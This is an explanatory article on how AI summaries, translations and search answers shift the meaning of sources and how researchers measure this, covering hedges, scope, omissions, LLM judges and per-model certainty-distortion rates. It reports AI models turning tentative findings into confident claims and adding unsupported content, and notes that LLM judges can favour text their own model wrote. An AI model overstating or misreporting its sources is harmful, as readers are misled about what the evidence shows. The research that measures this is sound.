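# How AI Summaries, Translations and Search Answers Change the Meaning of Their Sources

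## What happens to a text between its source and its reader?

Many people now read news, research and web pages in a version that an AI system has written. They ask a chatbot for the main points of a report, read a foreign article in machine translation, or type a question into a search engine and read the paragraph above the links. A system that produces such a version is an AI intermediary, and the document, page or recording it works from is the source text. Press officers, journalists and human translators have long done similar work, and researchers were measuring how their versions of scientific findings differed from the originals well before chatbots existed.

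A single cautious sentence can show how meaning shifts. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) concluded that when health and science news is "directly inspired by press releases", the main source of exaggeration "appears to be the press release itself". The first quoted phrase limits the finding to one kind of news. "Appears" is a hedge, a word that weakens a claim. The three rewrites below are invented examples of ordinary changes.

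| Version | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, condensed | In health and science news directly inspired by press releases, the main source of exaggeration appears to be the press release itself. | |
| Summary | Press releases appear to be the main source of exaggeration in health and science news. | The hedge survives. The finding now covers all health and science news, including stories that no press release prompted. |
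| Spanish translation | En las noticias de salud y ciencia basadas en comunicados de prensa, la principal fuente de exageración es el propio comunicado. | The limit survives. "Appears to be" has become *es*, "is". |
| Search answer to "Why is science news exaggerated?" | Science news is exaggerated because university press offices hype findings to get coverage. | Hedge and limit are both gone. The blame falls on universities, though the new releases in this study came from journals, and a motive has appeared that the researchers did not test. |

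All three read well. The search answer would probably link to the real paper, and a reader who glanced at that page would see that it covered the right subject.

### How the system produces its version

A large language model writes a summary one token, meaning a word or fragment of a word, at a time. Software first splits the user's instruction and the source text into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation over everything so far, until it reaches a token that marks the end. Translation and simplification work the same way with a different instruction. The result is mostly new prose, with few sentences copied whole from the source.

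The probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words depend on the text it is given and on patterns it learned in training. Both usually favour the same wording. But the basic procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the source, and a genre that favours confident wording can lead the model to replace "may cause" with the equally fluent "causes". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. Some adopted the stock phrases of science journalism and stronger verbs such as "discovered".

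A search answer adds several steps before and after the writing. Engineers call the arrangement retrieval-augmented generation.

1. The system turns the question into one or more search queries and retrieves pages. If the best page is missing from the results, the later steps have no way to recover it.
2. Software cuts the pages into passages and scores each one for relevance, often by converting question and passage into lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts are about similar things. A passage can score well while its caveat sits two paragraphs further down and never reaches the model.
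3. The model receives the question with the selected passages and writes an answer, token by token as before. Here it can join a number from one page to a condition from another.
4. The system attaches links. Either the model outputs a source marker as it writes, or a separate program matches finished sentences to passages afterwards. A link is evidence that the system matched a page to a statement, which is weaker than evidence that the page supports it.

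Products differ in the details, and some go round the first two steps several times before any writing starts.

### The kinds of change

A change in certainty is the easiest to miss, because it can depend on one word. In a real radiology report cited by Belem and colleagues, the radiologist described extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone as possibly explained by chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other diagnoses. A paraphrase by Qwen3 8B, a small open model, attributed the space to the disease. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) uses a seven-level scale for claims about causes. Its upper levels also differ by only a word or two: wine "is associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" it, or "increases" it.

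Scope is the range of people, places or times that a claim covers, and stretching it beyond what the source supports is overgeneralisation. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paper that reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and dieting among adolescents. In the popular version, "fathers" became "parents", "adolescents" became "kids", and the talk "could" cause eating disorders. The scope widened and a correlation became a cause, but the claim was expressed with less certainty. A single score for "exaggeration" would not distinguish these three changes.

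The radiology paraphrase also left out the other diagnoses, which is an omission. A change in emphasis is harder to notice because every statement can be correct. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) says that operating income at Google's parent company rose 30 percent, while net income fell 24 percent, largely because gains on investments had turned into losses. A summary with room for only one of these figures could make the results look good or bad, depending on which it included. Framing is the choice of wording and emphasis that makes the same facts look good, bad or neutral.

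Attribution tells the reader whose claim it is. In the same article, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits the company's AI investments with driving growth in search queries. Without "Pichai said", the company's account of its own product reads as fact. Finally, a retelling can add claims, such as the press offices' motive in the invented search answer. Content that contradicts the source or cannot be found in it is a hallucination, even when it is true.

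### Faithful to a source that is wrong

That last point depends on the difference between faithfulness (agreement with the source) and factuality (agreement with the world). A text that accurately repeats a source's mistake is faithful but not factual.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports a survey in 27 countries and territories that asked people how often they click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Four percent of all respondents said always or often. Only 9 percent used chatbots for news at all, so the share among users must be around two in five. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* placed the 4 percent figure right after a statistic about "active users" and wrote that "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources". Readers would naturally take this to mean 4 percent of users,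 which is too low by a factor of about ten.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise The Decoder's article, and the summary states that 4 percent of chatbot users click through. The summary reports the article's claim accurately, but the claim is false because it uses the wrong base for the percentage. A summary that corrected the base without saying so would be factually right but would misreport the article. Which is better depends on whether the reader wants to know what the article says or how people behave, and a search answer often has to provide both at once.

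Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as separate from factuality because a rewrite that drops "may" from a claim overstates the source's certainty, even if the claim later proves true. They use the term "epistemic faithfulness" for preserving the degree of certainty along with the content.

### What a shorter text can afford to lose

There are far fewer possible short summaries than long articles. With a vocabulary of *V* words, there are at most *V*<sup>100</sup> summaries of 100 words, compared with *V*<sup>5000</sup> articles of 5,000 words. Most of these strings are nonsense, but sensible articles still outnumber sensible summaries. Many different articles must therefore share a summary, and the reader cannot tell from the summary alone which one it came from. A better model can choose more wisely what to leave out, but it must still leave something out.

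A reasonable test for acceptable loss has two parts. The source should support every statement in the short version, and the reader should not come away with a belief or decision that the full text would have overturned. The second part is needed because a summary can mislead even when every sentence is correct. By this test, a summary of the 2016 press-release study can omit that the coding sheet had 191 questions. But if it states that exaggerated press releases *cause* exaggerated news, it must also say that the study was retrospective and correlational.

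Whether a change in meaning matters depends on the reader. Belem and colleagues warn that the confident radiology paraphrase could lead a clinician to treat lung disease too early, but it would not mislead a relative who only wants to know whether the scan found a broken rib. Readers can also want information left out, and Wührl and colleagues accept that simplifying a text for lay readers may mean omitting some on purpose. Omissions are harder to justify in a translation or paraphrase, because the reader didn't ask for a shorter text.

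### How human intermediaries do

It would be unfair to hold AI systems to a standard that press officers and journalists never met. *Lost in Translation?* (Brechman, Lee and Cappella, 2009) compared 23 press releases on genetic research, covering several cancers, smoking and obesity, with the 71 news stories that followed. In about a third of cases, the claim in the news was more deterministic than the claim in the release. The study did not check the releases against the journal articles, so it did not count exaggeration already present in a release.

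For a 2014 study, Sumner and colleagues collected 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. Coders rated each text and counted a claim as exaggerated only if it went beyond anything in the paper. Two years later the team repeated the study with 534 releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*, and 582 news stories.

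| | Sumner and colleagues, university releases | Sumner and colleagues, journal releases |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with stronger advice than the paper | 40% | 23% |
| Releases with a stronger causal claim than the paper | 33% | 21% |
| Releases that overstate what animal or cell studies mean for humans | 36% | too few with news coverage for the full analysis |
| News with a stronger causal claim, when the release had one | 81% | 80% |
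| News with a stronger causal claim, when the release did not | 18% | 26% |

By these numbers, most of the exaggeration was in the text before a journalist saw it, though the 18 and 26 percent came from journalists themselves. Caveats carried over too. Only about one press release in seven had one, but when it did, the odds of a caveat in the news were more than nine times higher, and coverage did not drop. These data are correlational, and another analysis points to a different stage. *Distortions in Genetic Research News* (University of Pennsylvania, 2010) describes a later analysis by Brechman's team, which placed the main distortion between press release and news story. The two groups studied different fields in different years, so both may be right. Either way, an AI system that summarises a news story starts from an account that has already been rewritten twice, first for the press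 release and then for the news.

Working sentence by sentence, Wührl and colleagues paired 800 findings from papers in medicine, psychology, biology and computer science with their versions in science news or on Twitter, and had annotators with a degree in the field rate both.

| Change from paper to report | Science news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| Correlation, or no relation, became causation | 14.2% | 12.4% |
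| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| Less general | 28.5% | 16.5% |
| Clearly more sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% |

Certainty changed in 60 percent of all pairs, so it must have fallen in roughly 27 percent. Human reporting changes certainty in both directions, but more often toward the stronger claim. These rates are uncertain because the annotators agreed with one another only modestly. They are also higher than a random sample of science news would give, because the researchers had removed pairs in which the report nearly copied the paper.

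Belem and colleagues summarise this literature as showing that around 30 percent of human-written findings are inflated. That is fair as an order of magnitude, but it averages over quite different things, from invented causation in tweets (12 percent) to widened scope (67 percent), so a comparison with AI has to match like with like. The human rate can also fall, as the 2020 follow-up *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reported. The researchers believe that most exaggeration is an inadvertent result of trying to be clear and striking in a small space, and summarisers work under the same pressure.

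### How many people read through AI

The broadest figures on news come from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026), which is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 percent in 2025 to 10 percent in 2026, when it was 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. Only 1 percent of people call AI their main source of news. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42 percent ask follow-up questions, 34 percent ask for summaries and 30 percent want the news made easier to understand. A third say they use chatbots partly to translate news into their preferred language.

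The companies' numbers are far larger. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, and Xinhua reports that Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion. In search, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, above 1 billion monthly users. AI Overviews, the AI-written answers on Google's results page, have more than 2.5 billion, according to a Google figure in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. These totals overlap and cover every kind of use, so on their own they are weak evidence of how many people use these products for news. The survey figure is probably too low, because it counts people who go to a standalone chatbot for news but misses those who see an AI answer while searching. Google does not show Overviews for many breaking-news queries, but the Reuters Institute notes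 that it does show them for questions about the background to a story.

Among chatbot users, 44 percent trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. But professional journalists found a significant issue in almost half of the more than 3,000 answers about the news that they assessed for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by European public broadcasters and partners. Some readers do seem to have doubts. People who click through to the original story from a chatbot are more likely than those who come from search or social media to say that they want to verify the news or find out more about its source.

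## How can a change of meaning be detected and measured?

A reader can check whether an AI summary is faithful by comparing it with the source. A developer comparing twenty models on thousands of articles needs a program to do this, and has to define "the same meaning" in a way a program can compute. Researchers began by counting shared words, then moved to other methods as each one turned out to miss changes that an attentive reader would notice. They were late to measure changes in certainty, and most methods produce a single faithfulness score, in which a dropped "may" can easily go unnoticed.

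### Counting shared words

ROUGE, long the standard score for summaries, measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. BLEU does much the same for translations. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) illustrates errors with a news item about an Ebola vaccine that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved in 2019. Suppose the reference summary is "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019." A summary that replaces "approved" with "rejected" shares eight of its nine words with the reference and scores 89 percent. "US regulators first cleared an Ebola shot in 2019" is correct, but it shares only four of its nine words and scores 44 percent.

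A later score, BERTScore, converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context, so similar words such as "shot" and "vaccine" can match, as well as identical ones. It is much less useful for detecting reversals of meaning, and Pagnoni and colleagues found that it was poor at detecting errors about who did what.

The reference summary can also be a poor standard for comparison. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) used 500 BBC articles whose reference summaries were the journalists' opening sentences. In 77 percent of these sentences, annotators found something that the rest of the article did not support, usually because the journalist had added background. Today's models often write better summaries than the references in the standard datasets, according to *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization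 via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), so low overlap with a reference may only mean that the model's summary is better.

### Contradicting the source or adding to it

Maynez and colleagues also had the annotators mark every unsupported word in summaries by four systems of the time. They sorted the errors into two categories that researchers still use. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the source, usually by contradicting it, while extrinsic hallucinations add material that the source does not contain. For example, one source article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. A system that called Khan a "former London mayor" made an intrinsic error, and one that renamed Goldsmith "Nigel" made an extrinsic error.

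Between 73 and 79 percent of the systems' one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations, which add information missing from the article, were far more common than misuse of the article's own information. These additions were sometimes true. One system, for example, correctly supplied the year of the election, 2016. The researchers were willing to accept true additions, but over 90 percent of the additions were wrong.

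Pagnoni and colleagues divided errors into seven types, rather than two, to get more detail. The types include a wrong verb, a wrong person and a wrong order of events. For their FRANK dataset, annotators checked 2,250 machine-written summaries sentence by sentence and assigned each error to a type. They found at least one error in 60 percent of the summaries overall, in 92 percent of the one-sentence BBC summaries and in 43 percent of the longer summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* stories. The scheme places modality, the grammar of "may" and "must", under circumstances, so a dropped hedge falls into the same category as a wrong date.

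### Entailment and question answering

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. With the source as the first text and the summary as the second, it can check the summary without a reference summary. Early results were poor. According to *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), this was because the models had learned from pairs of sentences, but researchers were giving them whole documents. *SummaC* splits the documents into sentences, scores pairs of sentences and combines the scores. If the source says that the FDA approved a vaccine and the summary says that the FDA rejected it, the source sentence about the approval contradicts the summary and no other sentence supports it, so the summary should fail. The method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4 percent on six datasets, five points better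 than earlier work. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing gives 50 percent.

In a question-answering check, one model writes questions that the summary answers, another answers them from the source, and a program compares the answers. Suppose the source says the FDA approved a vaccine, but the summary says the agency rejected it. The question "What did the FDA do with the vaccine?" would expose the error, but "Which agency rejected the vaccine?" would not, because both texts yield "the FDA". Maynez and colleagues ran into this problem with a garbled summary in which a coal mine collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer from both texts was "coal".

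The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with human judgments of faithfulness. A correlation of 1 means that the summaries fall in the same order whether ranked by score or by human judgment, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

| Method | Maynez and colleagues | Pagnoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.21 |
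| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.01 and 0.08 (two versions) |
| Entailment | 0.43 | 0.14 and 0.30 (two versions) |

Pagnoni and colleagues corrected for differences between systems and datasets, because a score can look good merely by separating weak systems from strong ones. This correction probably explains part of the gap between the columns. Even 0.43 is a modest correlation, but entailment still had some practical value. When Maynez and colleagues used it to choose the best of four summaries for each article, the share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5 percent, from 27 percent for the best single system.

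The systems in these studies are now obsolete, but the studies' annotations are still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, includes a test in which a new model labels each of 1,250 old BBC summaries as faithful or unfaithful.

### Checking one claim at a time

A single verdict on a long summary can hide one error among many correct statements. Atomic-claim checking instead splits the text into single-fact claims and checks whether the source supports each one. "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014" contains three claims: the FDA approved an Ebola vaccine, it was the first, and the approval came in 2014. The source supports the first two but not the date, so the score is 67 percent and the checker can identify the date as the error. Researchers have adapted the method to search answers, for example with a five-label scheme for AI Overviews,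 and to links, which they score for citation precision and recall.

The splitting step can itself change the meaning. In the Ebola article, scientists first sequenced the virus's DNA and later ran successful trials. A summary that reverses the order will pass if the checker splits it into "scientists sequenced the DNA" and "scientists ran successful trials". Splitting can also drop hedges and attributions. For example, "scientists say a vaccine is unlikely this year" easily becomes "there will be no vaccine this year".

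### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades texts in place of human raters. In the simplest set-up, it receives the source, the summary and an instruction, and returns a verdict with reasons. Unlike sentence-by-sentence entailment checks, it can follow an argument across paragraphs. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists the subtle errors that now need to be caught in model-written summaries, including changed quantities, reversed cause and effect, and events in the wrong order. It also warns that judges can favour a text because of its position in the prompt or because the judge's own model wrote it.

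A judge is more accurate when it sees annotated examples first. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, which shows the judge several other summaries of the same article, with hallucinations marked by people, before the judge grades a new one. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), a judge given these examples agrees much more closely with human labels than a judge without them or a smaller model trained as a detector. The method needs human annotations for every source article, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than a live product.

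### Current hallucination rates

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has published how often models hallucinate when summarising since 2023. By late 2025 the top models had similar scores on its original test, and it introduced a harder one. The new test has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, in fields from sports to law. Each model must summarise every article in at most a fifth of the article's length, without inferring anything or using outside knowledge. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately.

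| Model | Summaries flagged as hallucinated | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.3% (lowest) | late 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 | above 10% each | late 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | late 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% | March 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | March 2026 |

The March figures come from Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post that quotes the leaderboard. Rates were higher for long articles and for complex ones, such as an electronics manual. Oddly, a small, cheap model did best, while models known for their reasoning did worse. This may be because stronger models draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids.

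A rate of 10 percent means that the detector flagged one summary in ten, however small the error, not that a tenth of the statements were false. The rate also includes the detector's mistakes, and the FaithJudge poster reports that trained detectors such as HHEM struggle with difficult cases. If a detector caught 80 percent of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 8 percent of faithful ones, a model that hallucinates in 3 percent of its summaries would show a rate of about 10 percent, and one that hallucinates twice as often would show about 12 percent. Small differences on the leaderboard are therefore weak evidence about which model is better.

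These rates suggest a large improvement over the 73 to 79 percent of 2020. Its size is uncertain because the older systems had learned from BBC opening sentences that were full of additions, and because people checked their output.

### A measure for certainty

None of these rates shows how often a summary turned "suggests" into "shows". For that, Belem and colleagues start from a function *c*, which gives the certainty a text expresses on a scale from 0 to 1. The change from source to rewrite is

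δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source).

A positive δ means that the rewrite expresses more certainty than the source, and a negative one that it expresses less. Certainty distortion, or CD, is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. CD-↑ is the share with an upward shift, CD-↓ the share with a downward shift, and the ratio *R* = CD-↑ / CD-↓ shows which way the errors lean. Here are ten invented pairs:

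| Source | Rewrite | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce pain. | The drug reduces pain. | up |
| The data suggest a link. | The data show a link. | up |
| The heart appears normal. | The heart is normal. | up |
| The shadow could be fluid. | The shadow is probably fluid. | up |
| Sleep improves recall. | Sleep may improve recall. | down |
| The trial proves a benefit. | The trial points to a benefit. | down |
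| The protein may serve as a marker. | The protein could function as a marker. | none |
| Prices will probably rise. | Prices are likely to rise. | none |
| We found no effect. | We detected no effect. | none |
| Smoking causes cancer. | Cancer can't be ruled out as an effect of smoking, which causes it. | none |

Certainty rises in four pairs, falls in two and stays the same in four. CD is therefore 60 percent, CD-↑ is 40 percent, CD-↓ is 20 percent and *R* is 2. A program that only counted hedges could misjudge the last pair, because the rewrite contains one ("can't be ruled out") and then states the cause outright.

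Both numbers are necessary. Three upward and three downward shifts in ten claims would also give 60 percent, but with a ratio of 1. The errors would roughly cancel on average, though six of the ten claims would still have the wrong strength. Neither number measures the size of a shift, so a change from "may" to "probably" counts as much as one from "may" to "definitely".

### How the certainty judge works

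The hard part is estimating *c*. Earlier researchers had trained small language models to score one sentence at a time, but the scores bunched near the top of the scale. One model gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver was important in a disease, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly instead of scoring each one separately.

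1. The judge receives the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which.
2. It writes out its reasoning about the signs of certainty in each, then picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.
3. The program repeats the question with the texts in the opposite order, because judges can favour a position.
4. If both answers point to the same text but differ in strength, the weaker one stands. If they point to different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

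The two orders gave conflicting answers for 7 to 13 percent of paraphrases and 10 to 18 percent of news rewrites, depending on which model wrote them.

The researchers first tested the approach on sentences that other models had edited to be more certain, less certain or equally certain, with 100 pairs of each. An early version of the judge, which had only three possible answers, identified 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases. It did worse on the equal pairs, labelling 62 as ties, giving inconsistent answers on 25, and reporting an increase in 9 and a decrease in 4. A set of rewrites with no real change in certainty could therefore show a distortion rate of about 13 percent, with more increases than decreases. The sample is small, and people also disagreed about the equal pairs, but low distortion rates still call for some caution.

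### Do people agree with the judge?

For the main validation, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 American adults with university degrees and excluded nine after quality checks. The remaining 129 each compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240, using the same five-point scale as the judge.

The raters did not agree very well. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Earlier studies of certainty found similar disagreement. Some readers take "our results indicate" as a firm statement and others as a cautious one, so many pairs have no single right answer.

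The researchers therefore tested whether the judge agreed with the average human rating more closely than a typical annotator did. They compared each annotator's ratings with the average of everyone else's, and the judge's ratings with the human average, using Kendall's tau-b, a correlation statistic that compares rankings. The mean correlation was 0.34 for the annotators and 0.47 for the judge. The best of the older trained scorers did worse than the judge, by 0.16 on average.

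This is good evidence that the judge can substitute for one randomly chosen reader, but weaker evidence that it is right about any particular sentence, since 0.47 leaves plenty of room for disagreement with the consensus. Rates over hundreds of pairs are more reliable than single verdicts, provided that the judge's errors are not all in the same direction. The validation also covers only single sentences that express the same claim. For whole documents, the researchers added a step that matches each source claim to its counterpart in the rewrite, but they have not yet validated this version against human ratings.

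### A checklist that asks about hedges

Another approach is to ask the judge many narrow questions. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write a checklist of 30 questions about summaries, six under each of five headings. One heading is "Certainty Calibration", and one of its questions begins "Does the summary omit hedging language". Several others bear on the kinds of change that matter here:

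| Change | What the checklist asks |
|---|---|
| Certainty | Does a hypothesis or preliminary finding become an established fact? |
| Scope | Does the summary exaggerate how strong or how broad a finding is? |
| Omission | Is a condition or exception missing that changes the interpretation? |
| Attribution | Does a claim by one study or person turn into a general consensus? |
| Time | Does a planned or proposed action appear as something that happened? |

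The judge scores each question from 1 to 10, and a program averages the scores under each of the five headings. A small neural network, trained on human-labeled English summaries, uses these averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful. For example, if a source says that a drug "may shorten hospital stays in older patients" and the summary says that it "shortens hospital stays", the summary should score badly on the questions about hedges and missing conditions. An editor could see from those scores what to repair.

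On news summaries in eight languages other than English, the checklist reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.9 percent with the judge model Qwen3-235B, compared with 70.1 percent when the model was simply asked for a verdict. But the human labels covered faithfulness as a whole, and nobody has used these data to show that the hedging questions catch dropped hedges. Every heading also includes at least one question about overstated certainty, so the five averages overlap more than you would expect from their names.

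### What still gets through

Most of these checks test whether the source supports what the summary says, so a misleading omission passes. Maynez and colleagues point out that a summary consisting of the article's first sentence would always pass an entailment check. "Alphabet's operating income rose 30 percent" would also pass, although it omits the fall in net income. Checking whether the summary supports everything in the source would flag every omission, and nearly all of them are harmless. Picking out the omissions that matter requires some idea of what would change the reader's mind. The document version of the certainty measure has a related gap. It compares only claims that appear in both texts, so dropping a caveat that had its own sentence in the source may not affect the score.

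Changes in tone go undetected for a similar reason. Vectara instructs models to maintain the tone of the passage, but its detector scores only factual consistency. A summary that sounds gloomier than the passage because of which facts it includes is still consistent with it if those facts are accurate.

Errors that the judge and the writer share are harder to find. Two models trained on the same science journalism may both treat "suggests" and "shows" as interchangeable, so the judge will pass the writer's mistake. Belem and colleagues checked whether their GPT judge favoured GPT models, and found that an older scorer of a different type ranked the GPT models in the same order. That makes favouritism less likely but does not rule out errors that all of them miss. The risk grows when models also supply the labels. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*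 used GPT-4o to mark unsupported passages in both its training and its test data, so an error that GPT-4o missed would be unmarked in both.

Most of this work is in English. Belem and colleagues tested only English, and they note that hedging conventions vary considerably between languages. The checklist was designed to work in other languages too, but its accuracy ranged from 85.5 percent in Spanish to 64.7 percent in Amharic. In Burmese it did worse than simply asking for a verdict.

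## Do AI rewrites claim more than their sources do?

AI rewrites usually claim more than their sources do, though some models tend to claim less, and most of the shifts are small. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Belem and colleagues used the judge described above to measure certainty, mostly in rewrites of single sentences. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured the scope of claims in chatbots' summaries of research.

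The two measures can give conflicting results for the same text. One abstract in Peters and Chin-Yee's collection reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. "Suggest" makes the claim more tentative, but the present tense extends it from the trial's participants to coffee drinkers in general. Peters and Chin-Yee counted this as an overgeneralisation, but a judge rating certainty might well have scored the summary as less certain than the abstract.

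### Rewriting a single sentence

Belem and colleagues took 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them tentative and half confident. Five models from different companies paraphrased every sentence. The models also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist would, and the X-ray sentences in plain language for a patient. The table gives the share of rewrites in which the judge found any change in certainty, and the ratio of increases to decreases.

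| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Ratio | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 25.8% | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 1.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 1.7 | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 2.0 | 31.1% | 18.2% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 1.0 | 38.3% | 26.0% | 0.6 |

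Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both science and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science but raised certainty much more often than it lowered it on X-rays. Llama was balanced on science but more often lowered certainty on X-rays.

In a typical example, a paper found that the role of workplace culture and peer influence "appears to be" significant in doctors' decisions about antibiotics. In Claude Haiku's paraphrase, the decision "is heavily influenced" by them. Some sentences that were not hedged also became more certain. Gemini, for example, changed a paper's "we show" to "our analysis proves".

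These rates include every shift the judge noticed, however slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs that the judge called clearly different, the rate for news rewriting fell from 44–75 percent to 4.3–15.6 percent. Four of the five models still raised certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they lowered it. So readers of AI-written science news will often meet slightly overstated claims, but clearly overstated ones much less often.

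The lowest figures also need care because the judge's false alarms alone came to about 13 percent in an early test. The 12.5 percent for GPT-5.4 nano on simplified X-ray sentences could therefore be mostly noise.

Very tentative and very confident sentences have little room to move except toward the middle, so some strengthening of the former and weakening of the latter is unavoidable. But on the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50 to 75 percent of the most tentative quarter of sentences and weakened only 20 to 50 percent of the most confident quarter. Of these four models, only Llama showed no upward lean. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the sentences that were already confident.

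### Are human journalists any better?

The dataset also contains a sentence from a human-written news story for each scientific finding. Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on these sentences and found a change in certainty in 23.9 percent of them, about half the best model's rate on the news task.

The researchers describe this as a rough check on magnitude, not a controlled comparison. The journalists were writing whole stories, possibly with more context and their own editorial goals, rather than rewriting a single sentence on request. The selection of pairs may also make the journalists look more careful than they were. The researchers kept only findings whose news version human raters had judged a close match, which probably removed some of the boldest human rewrites.

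The measuring method matters at least as much. Wührl and colleagues' annotators, using a different scale, put the human figure at 60 percent for similar pairs. That would suggest people are about as bad as the models, which range from 44 to 75 percent, while the 23.9 percent figure suggests people are much better. The comparison using 23.9 percent is sounder because the same judge rated both sets of writing, but a proper test, which Belem and colleagues leave to future work, would give journalists and models the same sentences and instructions.

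### Larger models

Most of the models in the first test were small and cheap, so Belem and colleagues repeated the news task with larger models from three of the families. The decreases in this table are the total minus the increases.

| Model, news rewriting | Any change | Increase | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
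| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The largest model in each family still changed the certainty of 46 to 70 percent of findings. Larger Claude models made considerably fewer of these errors than smaller ones, and larger Gemini models made slightly fewer. In the GPT family, size changed the direction of the errors instead of reducing them, and GPT-5.4 weakened twice as many findings as it strengthened. Belem and colleagues also found more decreases than increases for GPT-5.4 mini with the older scorer they used to check the judge for favouritism.

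This is an exception to the idea that AI rewrites overclaim, but it doesn't extend to medicine. When GPT-5.4 paraphrased X-ray sentences, it changed the certainty of 19 percent of them and raised it in most of those (16.2 percent of the total).

### Whole documents and repeated rewriting

People ask for a summary of a document more often than a paraphrase of one sentence. Belem and colleagues therefore had the five original models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts and summarise each in one sentence. The abstracts came from 2020, before chatbots were common, so people almost certainly wrote them. The models also paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports.

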